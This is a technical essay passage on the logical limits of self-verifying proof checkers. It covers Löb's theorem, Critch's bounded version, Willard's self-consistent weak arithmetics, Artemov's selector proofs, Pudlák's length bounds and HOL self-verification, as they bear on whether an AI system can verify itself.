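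In 1930, while trying to prove the consistency of a stronger theory within arithmetic, Gödel noticed that arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. He didn't yet have his incompleteness theorems, but this observation leads quickly to a form of incompleteness. Arithmetic can define provability, so the provable sentences and the true ones can't be the same. If everything provable is true, some truths must be unprovable, although this argument doesn't produce an example.

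### Adding consistency as an axiom

A core can't state its own soundness in a single sentence. The closest it can come is the reflection principle, a separate statement □*P* → *P* for each *P*. By Löb's theorem, the core can prove this statement only when it can already prove *P*. These instances are useless, because a core that can prove *P* doesn't need to infer *P* from its provability.

Adding the missing statement as an axiom gives a stronger theory with the same limitation. If *T* is consistent and proves no false claims that a number with some checkable property exists, then the theory *T*₁, which adds "*T* is consistent" to *T*, is also consistent. It is stronger than *T* because it proves *T*'s consistency, which *T* can't. But *T*₁ also meets the conditions of the second theorem, so it can't prove its own consistency. *T*₂, which adds "*T*₁ is consistent" to *T*₁, can prove that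 *T*₁ is consistent but not that *T*₂ is, and so on. Adding the whole reflection principle instead strengthens the theory more at each step, but the new theory still can't prove its own consistency.

Adding a single axiom that covers the new theory as well cannot close the gap. The diagonal lemma provides an axiom equivalent to "*T* together with this axiom is consistent", but the resulting theory proves its own consistency, so by the second theorem it is inconsistent.

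Alan Turing studied such sequences of theories in his doctoral thesis of 1938 and continued them past the finite stages. Stage ω combines *T*, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, and the next stage adds the statement that stage ω is consistent. Turing found that any true statement of the form "no number has this checkable property" is provable at the stage after ω, if one chooses the right description of stage ω. Solomon Feferman later obtained all the truths of arithmetic by using a stronger reflection principle and continuing through more stages.

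These results depend largely on how the stages are described, so they don't provide a way around Gödel. Turing's description is constructed so that it describes stage ω correctly only if the statement in question is true. Anyone relying on the proof must first know that the description is correct, which is as hard as knowing that the statement is true. Each stage proves more than the last, but no stage can justify trusting it.

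### Limiting the length of proofs

A real program can only search proofs up to some length, so perhaps it needs to trust only short ones. Let □<sub>*k*</sub>*P* mean "*P* has a proof of at most *k* characters". For any particular *k* and *P*, *T* proves □<sub>*k*</sub>*P* → *P*, because there are finitely many strings up to that length and *T* can in principle check them all. If one is a proof of *P*, then *T* proves *P*. If none is, *T* proves that □<sub>*k*</sub>*P* is false. With 50 symbols and a limit of only 100 characters, this means checking about 10<sup>170</sup> strings. Shorter proofs of □<sub>*k*</sub>*P* → *P* may exist, but *T* still needs a new one for each *k* and *P*.

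A useful core would need a general proof that covers every *k* at once, and this brings Löb's theorem back. Critch considers a statement *p*(*k*) about a number *k* and a computable length limit *f*(*k*), and proves the following, where the turnstile means that *T* proves what comes after it:

$$\vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\big)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \vdash \forall k>\hat{k}\;\;p(k)\quad\text{for some number }\hat{k}$$

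If *T* can show in general that any *p*(*k*) with a proof within the length limit *f*(*k*) is true, then *T* proves *p*(*k*) for all sufficiently large *k*. How fast the limit must grow depends on how many characters *T* needs to prove that a given proof exists. Critch expects this number to be roughly proportional to the length of the given proof in practical systems, in which case *f* only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*.

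The derivation follows Löb's but keeps track of proof length in characters. It starts from a formula *ψ*(*k*) equivalent to "if *ψ*(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)", where *g* grows faster than the logarithm of *k* but sufficiently slower than *f*. Combining two proofs by D2 adds a fixed number of characters. Applying a general theorem to a particular *k* adds about as many characters as it takes to write *k*, which is why *g* must grow faster than the logarithm. The bounded version of D3 adds the most, because it requires a proof about a proof. For large *k*, the total length stays below *f*(*k*), so the counterpart of line 7 still holds.

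Critch's main example is a program called FairBot that plays the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's code, searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other when *k* is large. Let *p*(*k*) be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". FairBot's code ensures that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*(*k*) holds, and *T* can prove this for every *k*, so *p*(*k*) holds for large *k*. The result is unexpected because it seems that each program's search would depend on the other's, so neither would find a proof and both would defect. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom at first gave the wrong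 answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

This helps FairBot, because the program makes the assumption true. A core that checks safety proofs, however, doesn't make a program safe by checking its proof. Suppose *p*(*k*) states that the *k*th program in some list is safe. If the core's calculus proved, for all *k* at once, that safety proofs of up to *k* characters are reliable, it would also prove that every program beyond some point in the list is safe, whatever those programs do. If any program beyond that point were unsafe, the calculus would be unsound.

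### What a core can still prove about itself

A core's calculus can prove that the core's program follows the calculus. This theorem has the form "if the program accepts *P*, then □*P*", which doesn't imply that *P* is true. Löb's theorem blocks only the further step from □*P* to *P*. The two steps are easy to confuse because people use the word "sound" for both.

*T* can prove many other facts about itself. It can confirm that a particular list of formulas is a proof, or that no contradiction has a proof shorter than a given length. It can prove "if *T* is consistent, then *G*", and it can prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*. It can also prove that its own checker always stops if the checker is simple, such as one that goes through a finite list once.

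The theorems also allow a different theory to prove that *T* is consistent. ZFC proves this for Peano arithmetic, as Gerhard Gentzen did in 1936 by assuming a form of induction that continues past the whole numbers up to the ordinal ε₀. His proof shows that the certifying theory doesn't need everything *T* has. But it always needs something *T* lacks, even when *T* is set theory. Paulson gives the example of an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that its existence would yield a model of set theory, so the usual axioms of set theory don't imply that one exists. The proof that inner HOL is sound had to assume a universe of sets for the same kind of reason.

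### Whether an AI can verify itself

People often cite Gödel, Turing or Rice to argue that no AI can verify itself. Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program stops. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. A checker that always gives an answer about safety must therefore be wrong about some program.

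Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that prints 0 and stops is easy to verify. An AI that verifies itself has only one program to deal with, and its designers can choose one that is easy to reason about. The theorem also allows a checker to decline to answer, as a core does when it has no proof.

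Gödel's theorems are more relevant, but they apply to theories, and a language model isn't one because it has no axioms or rules of inference. The set of sentences that a model asserts under fixed settings might contain *P* and *P* → *Q* without *Q*, or both *P* and its negation. The derivability conditions can fail too, since a model may assert *P* and then deny that it would ever assert *P*. To turn the set into a theory, one would have to add everything that follows from it. A single contradiction would then make every sentence a theorem, which seems likely for any current model. If the enlarged set were consistent and contained enough arithmetic, Gödel's theorems would apply to it, but the model might assert very few of its sentences.

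If a model sends its proofs to a kernel, the limits of the kernel's calculus apply to what the kernel accepts, whatever kind of program the model is. The claim that "no AI can verify itself" is then true if "verify" means proving the full reflection principle within that same calculus, but an AI can still prove that the code follows the rules, or prove a particular safety property that doesn't depend on the truth of everything the kernel accepts.

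### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A more recent argument avoids the question of whether an AI is a theory. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the FORC 2026 conference, require only that the AI be a program, which may be a language model. They define three properties:

- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
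- A group of people **trust** a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem states that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level in these senses. The simplest version concerns a system *A* that takes a program and may answer "well-behaved", meaning that the program always stops. *A* itself must always stop and must not use randomness. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does the opposite of what *A* predicts:

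```
procedure Gödel_program
    if A(Gödel_program) = "well-behaved" then
        loop forever
    else
        return 0
```

If *A* answered "well-behaved", the program would run forever and *A* would be wrong. An accurate *A* therefore doesn't give that answer, so the program returns 0 and stops. Anyone who assumes *A* is accurate can conclude from this that the program is well-behaved, but *A* can't give that answer.

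The full version also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. Instead of running *A*, the new program takes as input a program *P* and a supposed record of *A* examining *P*. If the record is invalid or doesn't end in "well-behaved", the new program returns 0. Otherwise it runs *P* on the same input and returns something different from what *P* returns. If *A* is accurate, any *P* it calls well-behaved stops, so the new program always stops too. If there were a valid record of *A* calling the new program well-behaved, then the new program, given its own code and that record, would have to return something different from what it returns. So no such record exists, and *A* has no chance of giving the right answer.

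A time limit doesn't help, for much the same reason that a length limit doesn't help with Löb's theorem. Panigrahy and Sharan describe search problems on graphs of any size *N* where a short proof shows that there is no path to the target, but *A* must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly *N* steps. They also replace perfect accuracy with calibration, which requires the probabilities of *A*'s answers to be within 0.25 of the actual ones. Any calibrated system that always stops will still always answer "don't know" on some program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99. Another version of the result covers properties such as never entering a harmful state, as long as *A* doesn't enter one itself.

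The mathematics is sound, and the paper presents it as a restatement of Gödel's and Turing's arguments. Its implications for AI depend mostly on the definitions. The human proof starts from the premise that *A* is accurate. A system could also output "if *A* is accurate, then this program stops", but the definition doesn't count that as a solution. The human goes further only by assuming the premise, and the setup doesn't require good grounds for assuming it. If *A* is not accurate, the conclusion of the human "proof" may be false.

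The same construction would work against a person if their judgements about programs could be written as a program. We could then build another program that does the opposite of what the person predicts. An accurate person couldn't certify it, but anyone who trusted that person could. By the paper's definition, an accurate and trusted person would then lack "human-level reasoning" too, which makes the term misleading. The theorem therefore shows a difference between a reasoner and the people who trust it, which is a much weaker conclusion than a gap between machines and humans. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior, and they distance their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's claim that human insight exceeds any machine's.

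The standard is also extremely strict, since one contrived program is enough to fail it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that *A* might solve very many interesting problems, but argue that worst-case limits are still worth knowing. They also suggest, more speculatively, that programs which call the AI examining them may not be far-fetched once AI systems are general-purpose. That seems plausible for software that uses an AI to review its own updates, although such software would rarely be written to do the opposite of the AI's recommendation.

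One could train a new system to recognise the program that defeats *A*, but the construction would then produce another program that defeats the new system. Similarly, adding a consistency axiom to *T* gives a theory *T*₁ that is still incomplete. For a proof-checking core, failing to certify these programs is ordinary incompleteness, which does little harm as long as the core is allowed not to answer.

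## Theories that prove their own consistency

Some consistent theories prove their own consistency. This doesn't contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because either the theory doesn't meet all of the theorem's conditions or the statement it proves differs from Gödel's. Dan Willard, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, weakened the theory in a series of papers beginning in 1993. The logician Sergei Artemov kept Peano arithmetic (PA) and changed what it has to prove.

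### Willard's arithmetic without multiplication

Willard looked for theories weak enough to stay consistent when given an axiom stating that the whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to any theory that meets the conditions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes the theory inconsistent.

*How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) builds arithmetic mostly from functions whose value never exceeds their largest input, such as subtraction (with 0 in place of negative results) and division (rounded down). Only addition and doubling can produce larger numbers.

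The theory lacks multiplication, but it can express that *z* is the product of *x* and *y*. If neither *x* nor *y* is 0, this holds exactly when *z* ÷ *x* = *y* and (*z* − 1) ÷ *x* < *y*, where division rounds down. For example, 12 is 3 times 4 because 12 ÷ 3 is 4 and 11 ÷ 3 rounds down to 3. The theory can therefore check any proposed product, but it can't prove that multiplication is total, meaning that every two numbers have a product.

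The axioms come in four groups:

- The first group defines 0, 1, addition and doubling.
- The second is a finite list that proves every true statement whose quantifiers all have upper bounds, so that a finite search can settle it.
- The third imports results from another theory, such as PA. For each statement *P* of the form "every number has this checkable property", it contains the axiom "if PA proves *P*, then *P*".
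- The fourth is a single axiom, which states that no such *P* and its negation both have proofs from the first three groups and this axiom.

If *P* is 0 = 1, the third group's axiom amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. So Willard's theory is stronger than PA in one respect, although it proves much less about which numbers exist. Willard proved that the theory is consistent if the imported axioms are true of the whole numbers and proofs use a method called semantic tableau.

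The usual diagonal argument fails because the theory's numbers grow too slowly. The consistency axiom can refer to itself, but Willard explains that deriving a contradiction from it takes a number that codes its own definition. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2<sup>1024</sup>, which has 1,025 binary digits, more than enough to code the ten steps that define it. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, whose 12 binary digits are too few. This is only the intuition; Willard published the full proof in 2005.

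### How close the limits lie

To prove *P* by semantic tableau, one starts with "not *P*" and draws out its consequences in a tree, which branches wherever there is an "or". The proof is finished when every branch contains some sentence and its negation. Willard's result also covers resolution, a related method, and a version of tableau that can use earlier theorems as lemmas if they are simple enough. It does not cover methods that include modus ponens.

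Even a change that adds no theorems can make the system inconsistent. One such change is to let proofs assume every sentence of the form "*P* or not *P*" as an axiom, though tableau can already prove them all. Suppose we have proofs of *P* and of *P* → *Q*. We can then start with "not *Q*" and split the tree into a branch for *P* and a branch for "not *P*". The proof of *P* → *Q* finishes the first branch, and the proof of *P* finishes the second. The new proof of *Q* is about as long as the two old ones combined, which gives tableau the efficiency of modus ponens. The consistency axiom now refers to this more efficient method, and the second theorem applies again.

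*About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (Willard, 2018) locates the limit more precisely. Assuming "*P* or not *P*" is safe if all the quantifiers in *P* have upper bounds, but unsafe if *P* may have the form "for every *x* there is a *y*" with no bound on either. In 2020, Willard conjectured, but had not proved, that the assumption is also safe if *P* has only one kind of unbounded quantifier.

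| What the theory can prove | Proof method | Can it affirm its own consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| Not even that every number has a successor | With modus ponens | Some such theories can |
| Every number has a successor | With modus ponens | No, given the usual laws of arithmetic |
| Every two numbers have a sum | Tableau or resolution | Some such theories can |
| Every two numbers have a sum | Tableau with every "*P* or not *P*" as an axiom | No, given the usual laws of arithmetic |
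| Every two numbers have a product | Tableau | Mostly not |

The second row comes mainly from work by Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay. The last row includes "mostly" because the choice of axioms also matters. Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) describes an unusual axiomatisation of a weak arithmetic with multiplication that can prove its own consistency for a proof method related to tableau, although a more natural axiomatisation of the same arithmetic cannot do so for tableau.

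HOL Light and Lean are far outside these limits. Both prove that every number has a successor, and both have the equivalent of modus ponens.

### What a core built this way could do

A core based on Willard's system would keep a good deal of mathematics. Whenever PA proves that all numbers have some checkable property, such as being the sum of four squares, the core could prove a counterpart of that theorem. For any fixed *k*, it could also prove that any two numbers up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> have a product, which is enough for reasoning about 64-bit multiplication in a processor.

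A core built on one of Willard's theories would have trouble with programs that accept inputs of any size. If numbers code files in binary, joining two files gives a number about as large as the product of their codes. The theory can't prove that every two numbers have a product, so the core couldn't prove in general that any two files can be joined. Very large numbers are also out of practical reach, since getting to 2<sup>2<sup>100</sup></sup> by doubling takes more than 10<sup>30</sup> steps. Willard considers this an acceptable loss for engineering. The tableau restriction is probably the more serious problem, because proofs without modus ponens can be enormously longer.

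The value of the system's statement of its own consistency is also debatable. The system proves the statement by citing an axiom. The version with "*P* or not *P*" as axioms contains a corresponding axiom and is inconsistent, so the axiom's presence is no evidence that it is true. The evidence comes from Willard's own proof about the system, which he carried out outside it. Willard accepts that the system only assumes its consistency, and says the aim was to find a theory that can include this assumption without contradiction. He thinks computers will need some such awareness of their own consistency to reason well. He may be right, but a designer who wants assurance would still have to rely on the outside proof.

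### Artemov's selector proofs

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, leaves PA unchanged. Let *C*(*n*) be the statement "*n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA". Gödel's consistency sentence, Con(PA), is "for every *x*, *C*(*x*)". Artemov instead takes consistency to be the series *C*(0), *C*(1), *C*(2) and so on.

PA proves each member of the series by checking the number in question, but Artemov wants more than that. A selector proof of a series has two parts. The selector is a program *s* that takes a number *n* and returns a proof of the *n*th statement. The verifier is a single proof in PA that the selector always succeeds:

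$$\mathrm{PA} \vdash \forall x\; \big(s(x) \text{ is a PA-proof of } C(x)\big)$$

Artemov traces the idea to David Hilbert, who asked for an operation on formal derivations together with a proof that the operation always works. Given a derivation *D* in PA, Artemov's selector does the following:

1. It calculates a limit *n* on the complexity of the formulas in *D*.
2. It writes down a truth predicate Tr<sub>*n*</sub> for formulas up to that complexity. Tarski's theorem rules out one truth predicate for all formulas of arithmetic, but PA can define a separate one for each *n*.
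3. It proves that the axioms used in *D* are true according to Tr<sub>*n*</sub> and that the rules of inference preserve this. So every line of *D* is true in this sense.
4. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true according to Tr<sub>*n*</sub>, and concludes that *D* does not contain 0 = 1.

These steps are mechanical, so PA can prove that the selector works for every *D*. This does not yield Con(PA), because the truth predicate changes with *D*, and the selector needs more and more of PA's induction axioms as the formulas get more complex. Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) shows that if some finite part of PA's axioms were enough for all the selector's proofs, PA would also prove Con(PA). The second incompleteness theorem therefore rules out any selector proof that limits the selector to a fixed finite part of PA's axioms.

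The method also works for stage ω of the series that starts from PA and keeps adding consistency axioms. Any derivation in stage ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is already a derivation at some earlier stage, PA<sub>*n*</sub>. Stage ω includes the consistency of PA<sub>*n*</sub> as an axiom, so the derivation does not end in a contradiction. Stage ω therefore has a selector proof of its own consistency.

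### The limit found by Kurahashi and Sinclaire

In February 2019 Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently pointed out to Artemov that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). The simplest explanation uses an equivalence that Gadsby proves. For a checkable property *F*, PA has a selector proof of the series *F*(0), *F*(1), *F*(2) and so on exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then every number has *F*".

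To see why the selector proof implies the conditional, suppose PA can prove *F*(*x*) for every *x*, but *F* fails for some number. Because *F* is checkable, PA can also prove that *F* fails for that number, so PA is inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in PA.

If PA had a selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), it would prove "if PA is consistent, then PA + Con(PA) is consistent". PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency sentence, which the second incompleteness theorem forbids. The technique still works for some smaller extensions of PA. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) uses it for extensions of PA by "slow consistency", a statement weaker than Con(PA).

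Gadsby's equivalence also suggests that selector proofs of a theory's own consistency are easy to construct, since the corresponding conditional is "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives a selector that works for any theory with enough arithmetic. The selector checks whether *n* codes a proof of a contradiction. If not, it writes out the check as a proof of *C*(*n*). If so, it derives *C*(*n*) from the contradiction by explosion. Artemov had described the same selector for PA, and says it is not a real consistency proof because it would hide a contradiction instead of ruling one out.

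### Is the series or the sentence the right statement of consistency?

Artemov argues that Con(PA) is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent. PA has nonstandard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra "numbers" greater than every ordinary number. In some of these models, an extra number satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", so Con(PA) is false there, although every *C*(*n*) for an ordinary *n* is true. No actual derivation corresponds to the extra number. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) calls it a "strengthening fallacy" to conclude from the unprovability of Con(PA) that PA can't prove its own consistency.

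Artemov also points out that mathematicians already accept selector proofs. PA's principle of complete induction is a series with one statement for each formula. The textbook proof shows how to derive each statement, and mathematicians accept that PA proves complete induction even though the series isn't a single sentence.

But the extra numbers pose the same problem for other statements about every number as they do for Con(PA). In a nonstandard model, "every number is the sum of four squares" covers them too, and nobody thinks that this sentence misstates the theorem. Artemov's verifier also begins with "for every *x*", and he acknowledges that it holds for nonstandard numbers as well, where the supposed proofs that the selector returns are themselves nonstandard.

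A proof in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (Artemov 2025) raises a further difficulty. The paper argues that PA's consistency is equivalent to the series, and that PA can prove this. To state the equivalence in PA, Artemov writes consistency as Con(PA) and "the series holds" as "every sentence in the series is true", using a truth predicate for simple sentences. PA does prove these two equivalent, but since it can't prove Con(PA), it can't prove "the series holds" either. The selector proof establishes only that every sentence in the series is *provable*. Concluding that every sentence is true requires a reflection principle that PA lacks.

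One might also object that an inconsistent theory would prove its own consistency too. Artemov replies that his proof consists of an ordinary mathematical argument, which would fail for an inconsistent theory, and a formalization of that argument, which shows that it uses nothing beyond PA. This is a reasonable way to count assumptions. However, the 2024 paper extends the method to every theory *T* in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, and nothing in the formal construction requires *T* to be consistent. It works even if *T* is PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1. Given a derivation of 0 = 1, the selector would use the derivation to prove that every line in it is true, prove separately that 0 = 1 is not true, and conclude that the derivation does not contain 0 = 1.

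So only the informal argument can distinguish a good theory from a bad one, and it assumes the theory's axioms. Artemov himself says that the value of such a proof depends on how far one trusts *T*. He adds, correctly, that the Gödelian side also relies on informal judgement. PA proves Rosser's consistency statement, but logicians dismiss it because they judge that it doesn't properly express consistency.

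The mathematics is not in dispute. Gadsby declines to take a side, and Willard called Artemov's earlier version of the result very useful but no panacea. Grobner places selector proofs between proving each *C*(*n*) separately and proving Con(PA), and doesn't regard them as a challenge to Gödel, which seems the most accurate description. Artemov has shown that PA can prove something uniform about its own derivations, but this result isn't enough to reassure anyone who doubts PA.

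### Whether a core could act on its own future proofs

Con(PA) would be useful to a core, although it is weaker than soundness. Suppose PA proves that a program never deletes a file, and the program then deletes one. The program's steps up to the deletion could be written out as a PA proof that it does delete a file, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, every "never" statement of this kind that PA proves is true. A core that could prove Con(PA) could use this argument to accept safety proofs that nobody has found yet.

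A selector proof does not allow this. For any particular number *t* and statement *P*, PA can prove "if *t* codes a proof of *P*, then *P*" by checking *t*. PA can also prove that it can do this for every *t* and *P*. But a core that already has the proof *t* can check it and accept *P* directly, so these results don't let it accept anything new.

The hard case is when the core has established that a proof exists but doesn't have the proof itself, for example because a successor will find it later. Gadsby considers the series "if *y* codes a proof that 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", for *y* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA proves each statement in this series, but it has no selector proof of the series. Adding a second selector, which proves that the first one's proofs are correct, doesn't help, because Gadsby shows that anything provable with two selectors is provable with one.

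Artemov's 2026 paper claims that selector proofs remove a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. This is true if self-verification means certifying derivations one at a time, after they exist. But the paper also shows that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so a core that used them would accept no new statements about its successors.

### Consistency up to a given proof length

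The second theorem still allows a theory to prove that none of its proofs up to a given length ends in a contradiction. Let Con<sub>*T*</sub>(*n*) be the statement "no proof of a contradiction in *T* has length *n* or less". A consistent *T* can prove Con<sub>*T*</sub>(*n*) for any particular *n*, and Harvey Friedman and Pudlák asked how short these proofs can be.

Pudlák showed in 1986 that, for a wide class of theories, the length only has to grow like a fixed power of *n*. Instead of checking every string, these proofs use a truth predicate for the formulas short enough to occur in a derivation of length *n*. According to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), the known bounds on the length of the shortest proof are:

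| | General result | Sharper result |
|---|---|---|
| At least | *n*<sup>ε</sup>, for some ε > 0 (Friedman) | proportional to *n*/(log *n*)² |
| At most | a fixed power of *n* (Pudlák) | proportional to *n* |

The sharper results hold for proof systems with an extra rule due to Rosser, and the sharper upper bound also requires *T* to have finitely many axioms.

*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains how the second incompleteness theorem follows from Friedman's lower bound. Con<sub>*T*</sub>(*n*) is only about log *n* symbols long, because *n* has about log *n* digits. If *T* could prove "for every *x*, Con<sub>*T*</sub>(*x*)", substituting *n* for *x* would give each Con<sub>*T*</sub>(*n*) a proof whose length also grows like log *n*. For large *n*, that proof would be shorter than the lower bound allows.

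Pudlák's upper bound also anticipates Artemov's result. In *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), Pudlák shows that a program can write out the proofs in polynomial time, and that a very weak theory of arithmetic can prove that the program works. Together these amount to a selector proof, and Grobner observes that Pudlák's 1986 paper already contained the technical core of the idea. The result also has a similar limit, since *T* + Con(*T*) cannot prove that any program writes out *T*-proofs of the bounded consistency of *T* + Con(*T*). Pudlák conjectures that *T* has no polynomial-length proofs of these statements at all, verified or not.

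For a core, the bounds mean that a certificate must be about as long as the longest proofs it covers. Under the sharper bounds, a certificate covering proofs of up to *n* symbols, say a billion, would have a length roughly proportional to *n*, and could be shorter by at most a factor of about (log *n*)². The certificate is also a proof in *T*, so it gives little reassurance to someone who already doubts *T*.

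Such a person would want a proof in a weaker theory. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes an imaginary sceptic called Ulphia, who may find only bounded consistency statements meaningful and accepts only weak principles of reasoning. Pudlák and others conjecture that in such weak theories, proofs that PA has no contradiction of length *n* or less grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. If they are right, any proof short enough to show Ulphia would rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself, and she could still think it worth searching for longer ones.

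## Proving that a core is sound

People who prove a working core sound use simpler methods than Willard's or Artemov's. They either reason in a theory slightly stronger than the core's own calculus or prove slightly less than its full consistency. Much of the work is showing that the program follows the calculus, and Gödel's second theorem doesn't rule out such a proof.

### The parts of a soundness proof

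In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. The theorems are about inner HOL and are proved in outer HOL, as in Fallenstein and Kumar's later work.

Harrison begins the proof by defining a data type in outer HOL whose members are the expressions of inner HOL, with one constructor each for variables, equality, the choice operator, applications and abstractions. Each inner formula is then a tree, so Harrison can reason about it in outer HOL just as he would about a list or a number. The data type also includes ill-typed expressions, such as a truth value applied to an argument, so many of the lemmas apply only to well-typed ones. Harrison then defines "provable" inductively, with a clause for each rule.

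Next, inner HOL needs a model. As in Hales's argument, each type becomes a set, and each well-typed expression gets a value in the set for its type. A function type becomes the set of all functions from one set to another. An equation is true if its two sides have the same value.

Harrison then shows that each rule leads only from truths to truths. For TRANS, if *s* has the same value as *t*, and *t* has the same value as *u*, then *s* has the same value as *u*. The hardest case is INST_TYPE, which replaces a type variable with a type. HOL allows two different variables to have the same name if their types differ, so λ*x*:bool. *x*:α is a function that ignores its argument and always returns the other *x*. If a kernel replaced α with bool and did nothing else, it could prove a contradiction:

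1. (λ*x*:bool. *x*:α) ⊤ = *x*:α (the function ignores ⊤)
2. (λ*x*:bool. *x*:bool) ⊤ = *x*:bool (line 1, with bool for α)
3. (λ*x*:bool. *x*:bool) ⊤ = ⊤ (the function now returns its argument)
4. ⊤ = *x*:bool (lines 2 and 3)
5. ⊤ = ⊥ (line 4, with falsity for *x*)

HOL Light avoids this by renaming the bound variable before line 2. Its code first tries the replacement without renaming. If a free variable would become bound, the code raises an exception, picks a new name and tries again. Harrison had to prove that the retries end. He writes that almost all implementation bugs in HOL Light and other versions of HOL have involved renaming. Paulson notes that bound variables have also led to errors in published proofs, and reports that a proof of Gödel's first theorem in Coq needed 1,900 lines for a few facts about substitution.

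Once every rule has passed, the consistency of inner HOL follows as in Hales's argument. To cover the program as well, Harrison transcribed the kernel's OCaml functions into HOL definitions of much the same shape. HOL has no exceptions, so his version of the renaming function returns either a result or a marked clash. He left out the kernel's two rules for adding definitions and the comparisons of memory addresses that let the OCaml code avoid rebuilding unchanged expressions. His theorem is therefore about the transcription, which someone has to compare with the OCaml code by eye.

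### Why infinity needs a stronger theory

Harrison proved two results. In the notation below, ∞ is HOL Light's axiom of infinity, *I* is an extra axiom about large sets, and Con means "is consistent":

$$\vdash_{\text{HOL}} \mathrm{Con}(\text{HOL} - \infty) \qquad\qquad I \vdash_{\text{HOL}} \mathrm{Con}(\text{HOL})$$

Without the axiom of infinity, the model needs only one individual. It then has two truth values, four functions from truth values to truth values, sixteen functions from those four functions to truth values, and so on. Every type is finite, so all of them fit inside one infinite set, and full HOL Light can prove that such a set exists.

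With the axiom of infinity, the individuals must form an infinite set, such as the whole numbers. The functions from individuals to truth values then form a larger infinite set, the functions from those to truth values form a still larger one, and the series never ends. The model needs a set big enough for all of them, and HOL can't prove that one exists. Axiom *I* provides a type that is larger than the whole numbers and larger than the collection of subsets of any set smaller than itself. Ordinary set theory proves that such a set exists, so the axiom is unlikely to worry mathematicians. Apart from axiom *I*, the two proofs differ only in a final step that deals with the axiom of infinity.

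Neither result proves HOL's consistency in HOL, so Harrison admits that one could call both pointless. But the first needs no new axiom and still covers most of the bugs he worried about, because a renaming bug normally produces a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, as in lines 1 to 5 above.

Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL*, examine the same boundary in Isabelle/HOL. Their inner logic is Church's simple type theory with fifteen rules. It is simpler than HOL Light's logic in some ways, with no type variables or choice operator. They sort results into two tiers. Plain Isabelle/HOL is enough to prove those in the first, while proofs of those in the second also need a large universe of sets.

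Without an axiom of infinity, the inner logic's consistency is on the first tier, again because the logic has a model with one individual. Gödel's second theorem doesn't prevent a consistency proof here, because every type in the model is finite, and a calculus with such a model is too weak for arithmetic. Isabelle/HOL does need its own axiom of infinity, if only because the proof covers infinitely many formulas and derivations. A logic this weak still has uses. Benzmüller and Kirchner mention LogiKEy, which encodes ethical and legal theories in higher-order logic without assuming infinity in them.

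They add infinity with an axiom that goes back to Richard Dedekind and is essentially the one in HOL Light. Under this axiom, some function from individuals to individuals never gives the same output for two different inputs, yet misses at least one individual. Adding one is such a function on the whole numbers, because it never produces 0. A finite set has no such function, since distinct outputs for all its members would use up the whole set. The axiom is therefore false in every finite model, including the one with a single individual.

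Plain Isabelle/HOL can't build an infinite model with all the functions, because it can't prove that any single type is big enough to hold every level. Models with fewer functions can be small enough, but the usual method for constructing one that satisfies Dedekind's axiom starts by assuming that the axiom is consistent. Benzmüller and Kirchner argue that Gödel's theorem rules out every other method, at least if the inner logic also includes choice. That logic can imitate the core of Isabelle/HOL, so a consistency proof for it would amount to Isabelle/HOL proving its own consistency. They have not formalized this part of the argument.

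For the second tier, they add a type of sets satisfying the ZFC axioms, which Paulson had developed for Isabelle/HOL. They then prove that the inner logic with infinity and choice is consistent. The proof uses much less than full set theory, relying on seven assumptions that are mostly about which collections are "small". For example, the individuals form a small collection, and so do the small subcollections of any small collection. In the model they build, the set for each type lies only finitely many power-set steps above the whole numbers. Benzmüller and Kirchner leave open whether all seven assumptions are necessary.

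### What completeness adds

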